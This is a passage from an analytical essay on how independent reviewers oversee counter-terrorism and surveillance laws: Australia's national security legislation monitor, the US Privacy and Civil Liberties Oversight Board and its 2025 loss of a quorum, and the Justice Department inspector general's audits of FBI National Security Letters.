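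The questioning power then became permanent in 2026. It had always had an expiry date, so Parliament had to debate it every few years. Hawke (2026), supporting the change from the opposition benches in the speech *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*, explained that an earlier bill had extended the warrants only to March 2027. The second bill removed the expiry date. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Powers to Be Made Permanent* (2026) reported that the bill, as introduced, would also broaden the power again by adding subjects such as sabotage and serious threats to Australia's borders. The Echo's *The law of silence* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the bill on 20 August 2026.

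Parliament passed each of these changes openly. But a power that ministers defended in 2003 as a temporary response to terrorism now has no end date and covers much more than terrorism. The Monitor can still review the power, but no future deadline will force Parliament to read the Monitor's reports.

### Preventative detention orders

In his December 2012 report, Walker also recommended repealing preventative detention orders. Parliament had created these in 2005 so that police could hold someone without charge to prevent an imminent attack or preserve evidence of a recent one. Federal law allows detention for up to 48 hours, and state laws allow up to 14 days. Walker thought ordinary powers of arrest were enough, and the federal police had never obtained an order. A separate review for the federal and state governments also recommended repeal in 2013.

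Parliament has kept the orders anyway. Ferris (2023), in *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023*, noted that the bill would extend them for the fifth time, to 7 December 2026. A new bill extends them to 7 December 2029. Leeser (2026), in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, told the House of Representatives that the opposition would not oppose it there. On 20 November 2026, Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported that another counter-terrorism bill had passed. This was very probably the same bill, and if so, Parliament has extended the orders for another three years.

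Parliament repealed ASIO's unused detention warrant but kept the unused preventative detention orders available to police, partly because the Monitors disagreed about the orders. In 2017 James Renwick, the third Monitor, applied the same statutory test as his predecessors and recommended keeping the orders for five more years. Walker and Gyles had agreed that ASIO's warrant should go, so governments that wanted to keep it could not cite a Monitor in support. ASIO, unlike the police, also expected a replacement for its power.

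Legislators have also been willing to disregard disuse entirely. In 2021 the joint committee found that police had never used a related set of powers to stop, search and seize without a warrant. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Consideration of the Bill*, the committee nevertheless called them an important part of the counter-terrorism framework and recommended extending them. Andrew Wallace MP made the best case for this view in August 2026, saying that such provisions "can be mistaken for administrative housekeeping until an agency needs them". He has a point, but the same could be said of any emergency power, however excessive. If disuse never counts against a power, reviewers have very little evidence with which to apply the necessity test.

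### The attempt to abolish the office

In March 2014 Tony Abbott's Coalition government introduced a bill to abolish the Monitor as part of a campaign to cut red tape. Ministers argued that the office duplicated the work of other oversight bodies. Walker's term ended that April and nobody replaced him.

The government dropped the bill in July. By then Australians were travelling to fight in Syria and Iraq, and ministers wanted substantial new powers in response. At about the time they introduced the first of their new security bills, they announced that they would keep the office. The timing suggests that the Monitor survived because the government needed a visible check to accompany the powers it was asking Parliament to grant.

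However, there was no monitor when one would have been most useful. Parliament passed two major security laws in October 2014, but Gyles did not take over until December. Blackbourn counted five new counter-terrorism laws between Walker's departure and the time she wrote.

One of the October laws made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to disclose information about certain secret ASIO operations. Journalists objected, and the government asked Gyles to examine how the offence affected them. In 2015 he recommended treating outsiders such as reporters more leniently than officials, and Parliament amended the law in 2016. This is probably the Monitor's clearest success in narrowing a power that the government wanted to keep. The amendment came about two years after the law passed, and journalists' complaints had already made the offence awkward for ministers.

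### Reports and responses since 2023

Later Monitors have continued to recommend repeal. In March 2023 Grant Donaldson, the fourth Monitor, reviewed the part of the Criminal Code that deals with terrorist offenders who have finished their sentences. He recommended abolishing continuing detention orders, under which a court can keep such a person in prison for up to three more years at a time. The government tabled its response more than three years later, alongside the 2026 bill. In *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (2026), ministers Rowland and Burke wrote that they had "carefully considered" his recommendations. But the bill extends post-sentence orders to December 2029. It also makes control orders, which Walker had wanted to repeal in 2012, the main federal tool for managing serious terrorist offenders in the community.

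In 2024 Jake Blight, Donaldson's successor and the first full-time Monitor, reviewed the secrecy offences that Parliament had rewritten in 2018. He objected to letting a security marking substitute for proof of harm, because a person could then commit a serious crime by passing on a document that an official had classified too cautiously. The government was already conducting its own review. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence and Security Committee supports AFP counter-terrorism powers Bill* (2023), ministers had asked to extend certain secrecy offences by 12 months, to December 2024, while that review continued.

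Blight's last report, on the definition of a terrorist act, followed a 15-month review that he started on his own initiative. According to LSJ's *ideology and terrorism report considers definitions*, an act that meets the definition stops being an ordinary crime and can carry life imprisonment, a presumption against bail and orders that continue after the sentence. INSLM's *Defining terrorism* (2026) notes that the definition has not changed since 2002, while the powers and offences attached to it have grown significantly in number and range. A law can therefore expand without any change to its central definition. Each new power may look modest when Parliament adds it, because the definition is already familiar, but together these additions make the consequences of meeting the definition heavier.

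Blight delivered the report on 20 October 2026, and the government released it on 19 November, a day before the deadline. According to *Law Council lauds report on Criminal Code's 'terrorist act' definition* (So, 2026), he recommended taking threats out of the definition and making them a separate offence. He also wanted the law to specify when damage to property or electronic systems counts as terrorism. He proposed removing "religious" motives as a separate category because a broad definition of ideology would cover them, and he did not expect this change to limit prosecutions.

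The Monitor would widen the definition of terrorism in one respect, to include acts meant to coerce or intimidate international organisations. He also called for an independent investigation of what keeps children out of terrorism, since children made up about two-thirds of the people charged with terrorism in 2026.

The Lowy Institute's *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?* found the overall push towards a narrower definition unusual. Officials often argue that the law must expand because terrorism has changed. Blight agreed that terrorism had changed, but mostly concluded that the definition should be narrower. He held his public hearings only three months after the Bondi attack of December 2025, which the government cited as a reason for strengthening its powers.

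Unlike Hall in Britain, Blight put his limit on property damage among his formal recommendations, so ministers will find it harder to reply without taking a position on it.

Earlier attempts to change the definition give little reason to expect quick action. Coyne, Taylor and Thomson (2025), of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Blight that seven federal and state reviews had already recommended changes and that governments had implemented none of them. This count is not a success rate for the Monitor, because it covers only recommendations about this definition and the Monitor's office did not conduct all seven reviews. They considered the record significant and preferred to keep the definition with minimal revision. The Law Council, which represents Australian lawyers, welcomed many of Blight's proposals.

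### More calls for repeal, but little repeal

Australian Monitors have called for repeal more often than their British counterparts. Walker opposed three major powers in a single report, Gyles repeated one of those objections, and Donaldson asked Parliament to abolish continuing detention. In Britain, Carlile wanted fewer stop-and-search operations rather than repeal, and Hall mostly asked for information in his latest recommendations.

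The statutory question probably explains some of this. It lets a Monitor recommend abolition without appearing to exceed the role, and it makes an unused power an obvious candidate for repeal. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Renwick and Walker answered the same question differently. British reviewers can also consider necessity when a government asks them to, as Anderson did with bulk surveillance. Australia has no national bill of rights and no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights, so its Monitors may have felt a greater need to raise objections that British reviewers could leave to judges.

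The number of times the Monitor called for repeal is a poor guide to how much Parliament repealed. A government can act quickly when it likes the alternative. In his 2019 review of citizenship, Renwick recommended ending a rule under which Australians with a second nationality automatically lost their citizenship through terrorist conduct, and proposed giving the decision to a minister. Security agencies had found the automatic rule awkward, and Parliament replaced it within about a year. Parliament took eight years to repeal ASIO's detention warrant, and did so only when a replacement was ready. When the Monitor asked governments to give up a power without a replacement, as with preventative detention orders, they generally kept it.

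## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The closest American equivalent to the British and Australian reviewers is the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Congress created it in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended that someone inside government watch over civil liberties. At first the board was part of the White House, and its members served at the President's pleasure. White House staff edited its first report so heavily that one member resigned. In 2007 Congress made the board a separate agency within the executive branch and removed the provision that members served at the President's pleasure. But it did not say when a President could dismiss a member, and in 2025 that omission became the central issue in a lawsuit.

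The President nominates the members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may come from the same party, and only the chair works full time. Members can examine classified programmes and demand records from agencies, but they cannot stop a programme or order a remedy. They advise the President and Congress, and publish as much of their findings as secrecy allows.

A board drawn from both parties has an advantage over a single reviewer because neither party can easily dismiss a unanimous finding as partisan. The board's weakness is that it needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot open or close projects, although staff can continue those it has already approved, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Presidents and senators had left seats empty long before 2025. The board had no members between early 2008 and August 2012, and it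 lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018.

### The telephone-records programme and Section 702

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about two surveillance programmes. Senators and President Obama asked the board, whose chair had started work only the month before, to examine both programmes.

One programme collected records of Americans' telephone calls under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI ask the special court that applies the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that almost every American's call records were relevant, because the NSA needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. Phone companies therefore sent the NSA daily lists of who had called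 whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Starting from a suspicious number, an analyst could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If everyone had called a hundred people, one search could reach about a million numbers.

In January 2014 three of the Board's five members concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful and should end. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the companies handed them over, and the majority did not think "relevant" could cover nearly every call in the country. The majority also concluded that the statute did not let the government demand records that did not yet exist, and that it allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to receive the records. They reviewed classified files and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete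 difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. The other two members, both Republicans, thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and wanted to keep the programme with more safeguards.

The other programme operates under Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008. It lets officials compel American companies to help collect the messages of particular foreigners abroad. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by PCLOB's staff, describes the process. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the categories of intelligence they want. The FISA court reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets, storing data and searching it, but it does not approve individual targets. Officials may not target Americans, but if an American writes to a target, the message can end up in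 a database that analysts may later search for the American's name.

In July 2014 all five members endorsed the core of the Section 702 programme as lawful and valuable. They counted about thirty cases in which it had alerted the government to a previously unknown terrorist or plot. They were less comfortable with searches for Americans, the unknown number of Americans' messages in the database, and "abouts" collection, in which the NSA took messages that merely mentioned a target. They recommended tighter rules but did not ask the government to end any of these practices. Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in January 2018.

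The telephone programme, by contrast, ended in November 2015. That June, Congress had passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215. The records then stayed with the phone companies, and the government needed the FISA court's approval to obtain those linked to a specific number.

The board was only one of several influences on this outcome, and the programme would almost certainly have continued without Snowden. It had run under court orders for seven years without the board publishing anything about it, and for most of that time the board had no members. In December 2013 a separate panel appointed by Obama advised the government to stop holding the records, and a federal judge in Washington ruled that the programme was probably unconstitutional. Obama announced on 17 January 2014 that he would end it in its existing form. The board published its report six days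 later, although its members had briefed him earlier that month. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The section was also due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it.

The board probably still had some influence. The appeals court cited its report and reached a similar view of what "relevant" meant. Snowden exposed both programmes and Congress ended only one, which suggests that the board's findings about their value mattered. However, the intelligence agencies also valued Section 702 much more, and many Americans minded the collection of their own records more than the surveillance of foreigners. The board made the telephone programme harder to defend and Section 702 easier, but it is hard to say by how much.

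The end of "abouts" collection is similarly hard to attribute. The board had expressed doubts about it in 2014, but the NSA did not suspend it until 2017, after the FISA court learned that analysts had broken the rules for searching this material. Congress banned it completely in 2024.

### The divided report of 2023

When the board reported on Section 702 again in September 2023, it split along party lines. All five members wanted Congress to renew the law. The three Democrats also wanted the FISA court to approve searches for Americans' information, with a few exceptions, because the FBI had repeatedly made improper searches. The two Republicans opposed this and proposed other reforms.

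In April 2024 the House of Representatives tied 212 to 212 on an amendment requiring a warrant for such searches, so the amendment failed. Congress renewed Section 702 for two years, with stricter internal rules for the FBI. A unanimous report from the board might have changed the result of the tied vote. But Congress had argued about warrants for years, and perhaps the board was divided for the same reasons.

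### Dismissals and the loss of a quorum

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their posts. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was due to leave soon and did not sue. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused to resign, and the White House dismissed them. The fifth seat was already empty, so Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left.

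LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. They alleged that the dismissals were meant solely to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that he accepted that the law did not expressly stop the President from dismissing members, but thought that dismissal at will conflicted with the board's nonpartisan, expert design. Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors* quotes his conclusion that the board's "structure and function" showed that Congress meant to restrict removals. He ordered the board to treat both men as members whom the President could remove only for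 cause.

On 1 July three appeals judges suspended that order while the government appealed. They wrote in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) that Congress must use very clear language to limit the President's power to remove officials, and that the board's statute has no such language. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit for officials who decide legal cases, but the board only analyses what agencies do and gives advice. The loss of the quorum did not persuade the judges, because the Supreme Court had recently let other dismissals stand despite a similar objection.

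The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the 2007 rewrite. Congress deleted the sentence that let the President dismiss members freely, which suggests that it wanted to protect them. But it did not add a protection, though it could easily have done so. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Justice Department called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created a restriction on removal in that rewrite.

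The government appealed after LeBlanc and Felten won in the lower court. In October the appeals court put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in January 2026. Felten's right to remain in his seat ended on January 29, 2026, so a final victory for the two members could restore only LeBlanc, whose term runs until January 2028. With LeBlanc and Williams, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum.

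### Trump v. Slaughter and bodies that only advise

The Supreme Court decided the FTC case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority struck down that protection, reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

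Unlike the FTC, the privacy board does not write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies, and parts of the opinion suggest that the rule might not cover such a body. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and accepted that a body with no executive power need not fall under the rule. It also cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate.

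Other parts of the majority opinion count against the board. The majority wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". The privacy board is part of the executive branch, and the President appoints its members, who advise both him and Congress. The appeals judges had already described the members as principal officers who report only to the President.

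The board could hardly rely on the exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision on the same day. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Court based that exception on the independence of the country's first national banks. The board dates from 2004 and has no comparable history.

*Slaughter* also leaves open whether the board's own statute protects its members. If it does not, the President can dismiss them whether or not they exercise executive power. Courts are less likely to infer that Congress protected the members without saying so, because the board decides no cases. But Congress has a better argument that it could protect them expressly, because the board exercises so little power over anyone, though nobody has yet tested that argument with a clearly worded statute.

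The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a President's influence over regulators, since a regulator with too few members cannot act. Quorum rules have the opposite effect on an oversight board. If a President leaves its seats empty, formal oversight stops while the agencies continue their surveillance.

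### The staff report of April 2026

The board's staff have continued to publish reports. In October 2024, while the board still had a quorum, it adopted a policy allowing staff to release reports without a quorum under certain conditions. That December, it approved a third review of Section 702. The staff released the review on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire, without a vote by a quorum of members.

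The Board's staff concluded that the United States is safer with Section 702 than without it, and that the 2024 reforms had so far been good for Americans' privacy. They reported that NSA information from the programme contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. From 2021 to 2024, the NSA's compliance rate for choosing targets never fell below 99.82 per cent. However, the staff admitted that they had too little data to assess the reforms fully.

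The staff worried in two places that officials were using the data too little. The FBI had sharply reduced its searches for Americans' information, and the staff feared that it might miss threats. The evidence for this was weak, since neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had systematically studied why searches had fallen. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called the concern a notable emphasis for a watchdog that has historically focused on misuse. The staff also thought that the current vetting of foreign travellers might fall short of what Congress wanted.

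Civil liberties groups rejected the report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union attributed it to a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". The board replied that its staff were following rules that a full board had adopted.

The critics are right that the board lacks independence, but that does not make the report's conclusions wrong. Democratic members also found Section 702 valuable in 2014 and 2023. The staff can still criticise an agency, and they later found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. But the board had no second member who could dissent. Readers in 2023 could compare the majority's case for court approval with the minority's objections, whereas in 2026 they had only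 the staff's conclusions and an article by Williams urging Congress to renew the law.

### How Section 702 has widened

The April report also records that officials targeted about 350,000 foreigners under Section 702 in 2025, compared with about 89,000 in 2013. The law has never limited the number of targets, so this heavier use does not necessarily mean that the power's scope has widened. But the 2024 renewal, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, did widen the scope in at least two ways.

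It added a new purpose, gathering intelligence on the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that cause overdose deaths. In December 2024, the government asked the FISA court to approve a separate counternarcotics certification. The court did so in February 2025 but rejected the NSA's and CIA's proposed rules for searching and sharing the data. By law, information about an American must be necessary for countering the drug trade, not just related to it. The judges thought this collection was much more likely than others to pick up information about Americans that failed this test.

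The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court accepted them in April. The court also demanded quarterly statistics on Americans' information and random samples of actual searches. In general, only the NSA and CIA can see the raw data, and they face extra limits on passing evidence of ordinary crimes to the police. The government told the court that these limits would help keep the certification from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control". The court provided this check before collection began. The board's staff described the process afterwards and said it was too early to judge the effect on privacy.

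The second change expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that a certain kind of company fell outside the legal definition of a service provider, and its appeal court agreed in 2023. The *New York Times* later reported that the case concerned a data centre. Congress responded by expanding the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Homes, restaurants, hotels and community facilities are exempt. But many other businesses have such equipment, so critics feared that the government could compel almost any of them.

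Before the vote, the Justice Department promised Congress that it would apply the new definition only to the kind of company in the court case and would report on its use every six months. The board's staff concluded that use of the definition had "remained circumscribed". The only evidence for this in the public version of their report is the department's own assurance that it was keeping its promise, though the classified version may contain more.

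Adding drug trafficking was an expansion but not scope creep, because Congress chose it openly. The provider definition is more worrying because Congress justified it as a fix for one kind of company but wrote it to cover many more. Only a promise by the previous administration keeps its use narrow, and a future Attorney General could abandon that promise without a change in the law. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that officials can still compel companies to help until March 2027, while Congress considers renewing the law.

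### Europe's reliance on the board

European officials also have an interest in the board's independence. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the EU's highest court struck down two earlier US arrangements, largely because of American surveillance. The current one, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, depends partly on a 2022 presidential order that limits surveillance and lets Europeans complain to a special review court. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, explains that the board oversees how agencies implement the order, advises on appointments to the review court and checks whether complaints receive prompt attention. According to another law firm, Neal Gerber Eisenberg, the European Commission relied heavily on the political independence of the board, the review court and the FTC when it approved the framework in 2023.

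Lawyers disagree about whether that approval can survive *Slaughter*. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the Austrian campaign group noyb says the FTC's loss of independence has major implications. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the ruling does not undermine the complaints system. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that EU and US officials said in November 2026 they were confident that the framework remained valid. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed to the EU's highest court. Europe's reliance on the board did not prevent the dismissals. In July 2026 Williams, still the board's only member, met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's continuing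 role.

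## The inspector general's audits of National Security Letters

The privacy board examined whether whole surveillance programmes were lawful and useful. When Congress became uneasy about National Security Letters (NSLs), it ordered an audit that would also check whether agents had followed the rules in individual cases. The FBI uses an NSL to demand a customer's records from a phone company, internet provider, bank or credit agency without going to a judge. It cannot use one to obtain the content of calls or emails, but the records can show whom people called and when, who holds an email account and where money went.

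### A lower standard and more signatories

Until 2001, before the FBI could demand a customer's records, a senior official at its headquarters generally had to certify specific facts giving reason to believe that the customer was a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act of October 2001 required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or espionage. The FBI could then demand the phone records of a suspected spy's landlord, if they were relevant, without having reason to suspect the landlord too.

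The Act also let the heads of all 56 FBI field offices sign letters and added a power to obtain full credit reports in terrorism cases. The FBI no longer had to suspect the person whose records it wanted, but it could not base an investigation of an American solely on activities that the First Amendment protects.

Congress made these changes openly, so they were not scope creep, but it had no reliable way to see how the FBI was using the wider power. When it renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006, it told the Justice Department's inspector general to review the letters' "effectiveness and use, including any improper or illegal use". The first report was due one year after the President signed the renewal, so Congress voted to keep the power before it had the inspector general's findings.

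### How the auditors checked the FBI's figures

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2007) published its first report on time. Its staff interviewed more than 100 people and read over 31,000 documents. They visited four of the eight field offices that had issued the most requests (Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco) and examined 77 investigative files, some of which filled the equivalent of 20 or 30 boxes. They took up to five letters from each file, 293 in all, and checked them against the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own policies.

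The auditors also compared the files with the central database that the FBI used to compile its figures for Congress. The files showed what agents had sent, so the auditors did not have to trust the FBI's count.

The auditors chose the files by judgement rather than at random, to cover different kinds of investigation, so their results could not establish a national rate of violations. But they had no reason to think violations were unusually common at the four offices, and the FBI later found a higher rate in its own random sample.

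### Why Congress did not know the scale

One letter can contain many requests, such as requests for the records of seven phone numbers. According to the FBI's data, it made about 8,500 requests in 2000, 39,000 in 2003, 56,000 in 2004 and 47,000 in 2005. The peak in 2004 came from nine letters in a single investigation, in which the FBI requested subscriber details for 11,100 phone numbers. Without those requests, the total rose moderately but steadily from 2003 to 2005.

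The share of requests that came from investigations of US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, rose from about 39 per cent in 2003 to 53 per cent in 2005. These percentages cover only about 52,000 of the 143,000 requests made in those years, because the FBI did not record a person's status when it asked only who held a phone number or email account.

The real totals were higher, since the files contained 17 per cent more letters and 22 per cent more requests than the database showed for the same cases. The classified figures that the Justice Department sent Congress twice a year were also too low. Each report covered only one six-month period, so almost 4,600 requests that staff entered too late for one report never appeared in the next. Another 477 were left out because of faulty entries, some caused by a default setting that recorded the number of requests as zero. The database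 had also lost an unknown amount of data in a malfunction, so the auditors could not determine the full shortfall.

Some of the gap was legal. The law required classified figures for only three of the five types of letter, and it required no public figures until 2006. The department's first public report gave 9,254 requests for 2005, about a fifth of the FBI's total. As the law allowed, it left out requests about foreigners, requests for subscriber details and requests for full credit reports. Companies were in no position to correct the public's impression. Glenn Fine, the inspector general who led the audits, told Congress that 97 per cent of a random sample of letters from 2006 ordered the recipient to keep them secret (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, 2008).

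Other mistakes caused the database to undercount the Americans involved. In 12 per cent of the files, it listed someone as foreign although the agents' own paperwork described that person as American or presumed American. The auditors found no cases of the opposite error. For some types of letter, the database listed the person as foreign unless staff changed the entry.

The FBI also had no figures on the most important change in the Patriot Act, which let it collect records about people it did not suspect. Five years later, nobody could tell Congress how many people the change had affected, because the FBI's database did not show whether a letter concerned the subject of an investigation or somebody else. Officials could not even estimate the proportion.

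### Violations that the FBI had not reported

FBI staff were supposed to report possible violations to headquarters within 14 days, and lawyers there decided which ones to pass to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board. The entire FBI identified 26 possible violations from 2003 to 2005. The auditors found 22 more that nobody had reported in just 77 files. The official number was therefore low because of poor reporting rather than good behaviour. The FBI did not issue comprehensive guidance on what to report until November 2006.

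Twelve of the 22 were the FBI's errors, and the other ten began when companies sent the wrong records or too many. Some errors were minor, such as a letter that cited the wrong legal authority for records the FBI could have obtained anyway. Others were more serious. Agents twice demanded full credit reports in a counterintelligence case, although the law allowed this only in terrorism cases. The auditors learned from the press about another case, in which the FBI used a letter to demand a suspect's housing, admission and health records from a university in North Carolina. The university refused because the law did not cover such records, and handed them over only after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

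The auditors could not fully check whether the right official had signed each letter and made the certifications required by law, because the FBI had no policy of keeping signed copies. Three of the four offices had not kept them, and the fourth had started only in the last year of the period.

The inspector general had a similar problem in judging whether the letters worked. Agents called them "indispensable" and "our bread and butter", and gave examples of cases where they had helped. But the FBI did not label information that came from a letter, so nobody could count how often it contributed to a prosecution, and the evidence of effectiveness came mostly from people who wanted to keep using the power.

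The FBI's internal legal review was weaker than it looked. A lawyer in each field office had to review letters before they went out. These lawyers reported to the head of their office, whose subordinates had already approved the investigation, and some were reluctant to object.

In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, his testimony after the report, Fine (2007) said his staff had found no sign that agents deliberately misused the letters. He blamed mistakes, carelessness, confusion, poor training and poor oversight. In most cases, agents could have obtained the same information lawfully if they had followed the procedures. He still called the FBI's failures "serious and unacceptable".

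### Exigent letters

The auditors also found that one headquarters unit had often skipped NSLs. It sent phone companies "exigent letters", which asked for records at once because of an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow. The first report counted 739. After a fuller investigation, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (Fine, 2010) revised the figure to at least 722, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers between March 2003 and November 2006.

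The practice began in New York after the September 11 attacks, when agents investigating the hijackers needed records quickly and sent letters as placeholders for grand jury subpoenas. Several of those agents later helped set up the headquarters unit and brought the practice with them, and it became routine there. Many letters did not involve an emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the subpoena mentioned in the letter. The people who signed the letters had no authority to sign NSLs.

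Employees of three phone companies worked inside the FBI unit, with access to their companies' databases. They sometimes drafted the exigent letters for FBI staff to sign. FBI staff also asked for records by email, in person or on Post-it notes, and obtained "sneak peeks" in which a company employee described the records or showed them on a screen. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". These informal requests covered at least 3,500 phone numbers. The unit kept poor records, so the true figure may be higher.

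In two investigations of leaks to the press, the FBI obtained reporters' calling records without the Attorney General's approval, which its rules required. In one case, the records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until the auditors found that agents had obtained them improperly.

Fine's conclusion that the misuse was not deliberate is less convincing for exigent letters than for ordinary NSLs. Staff may not have planned to break the law, but they did more than make clerical errors. They signed statements about subpoenas that they knew nobody had requested, and could not satisfactorily explain why. Some said they had inherited the practice or assumed that someone else had approved it.

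The FBI's own lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and did not stop it. They advised the unit to limit the letters to real emergencies and to issue NSLs promptly afterwards, and in 2006 they approved a revised version. That year, after the auditors started asking questions, officials issued 11 "blanket" NSLs to cover records that the FBI already had, in some cases for more than three years. The law does not allow the FBI to authorise such requests retrospectively. The FBI banned exigent letters after the auditors published their findings, having previously responded to the problem with advice and attempts to fix the paperwork.

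### What the FBI changed

The FBI reacted quickly to the March 2007 report. It said publicly that its director, Robert Mueller, was strengthening internal controls, barring certain practices and ordering an expedited inspection. Over the following year it introduced a new system for issuing and tracking letters, trained its staff and created an office to check compliance with the law. It moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It also reviewed the records it had obtained through exigent and blanket letters, and deleted the records for nearly 20 per cent of the phone numbers involved.

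The audits were probably the main reason for these reforms. The FBI adopted the reforms soon after the audits were published, and several closely match the auditors' recommendations. Before then, officials who had known about the exigent letters for more than two years had failed to end them.

The FBI also checked its own files, using a random sample of 10 per cent of the national security investigations active in its field offices between 2003 and 2006. Fine told Congress in 2008 that FBI inspectors had found possible violations in 9.43 per cent of the letters, compared with 7.5 per cent in the auditors' smaller sample. The inspectors counted at least 640 possible violations, which implied perhaps 6,400 across all field offices. Staff had reported fewer than 2 per cent of those 640 to headquarters before the review.

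When the auditors re-examined files in three field offices, they found violations that the FBI's inspectors had missed in their review. The inspectors had also been unable to find the records that companies had sent in response to many of the letters. Fine concluded that the review was not a fully reliable baseline for measuring later compliance.

Reporting improved while the first audit was still under way. FBI staff reported 84 possible violations in 2006, after 26 in the previous three years combined. Fine thought attention from the audit explained much of the increase, along with better training and guidance. A rise in reported violations can therefore be a sign of better reporting.

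Other problems took longer to fix. In 2008 the FBI had still not dealt with the field lawyers' dependence on their office heads, and a working group had not found an adequate way to limit how long the FBI kept information from the letters. In August 2014 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI and the department had fully carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations in the earlier reports. The other ten needed more work or information, and the office made ten new recommendations. The review covered letters from 2007 to 2009, so its findings on how the letters were used were about five years old when it was published.

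The number of requests fell in those years. The auditors could not fully explain the drop, but they reported one possible reason, which is quoted in emptywheel's *The FBI Has Serious Problems Counting Its National Security Letters* (2014). Two supervisors and a field lawyer said agents were using other investigative tools where possible because of the increased scrutiny. That would be a real gain if the other tools had stronger safeguards, but it might only have moved the problem elsewhere. Requests recovered to 54,935 in 2010, according to Security Magazine's *Audit Finds FBI Progress in Handling National Security Letters*.

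### What Congress left in place

The audits changed how the FBI issued and recorded letters, but not whose records it could demand. In the 2007 report, the inspector general made ten recommendations, none of them for Congress to restore the old standard. The only legislation the report proposed concerned the definition of telephone billing records. The auditors did write that agents could easily meet the relevance test, and asked whether agents should collect records about people two or three steps removed from a suspect without first checking for suspicious links. But they left such choices largely to better guidance and training.

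Congress banned the use of the letters for bulk collection in 2015 but kept the relevance test. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirms that the FBI still needs only to show that records are relevant to a national security investigation. This helps explain why better compliance did not narrow the power. Agents could have followed the rules and still obtained most of the information they had obtained irregularly.

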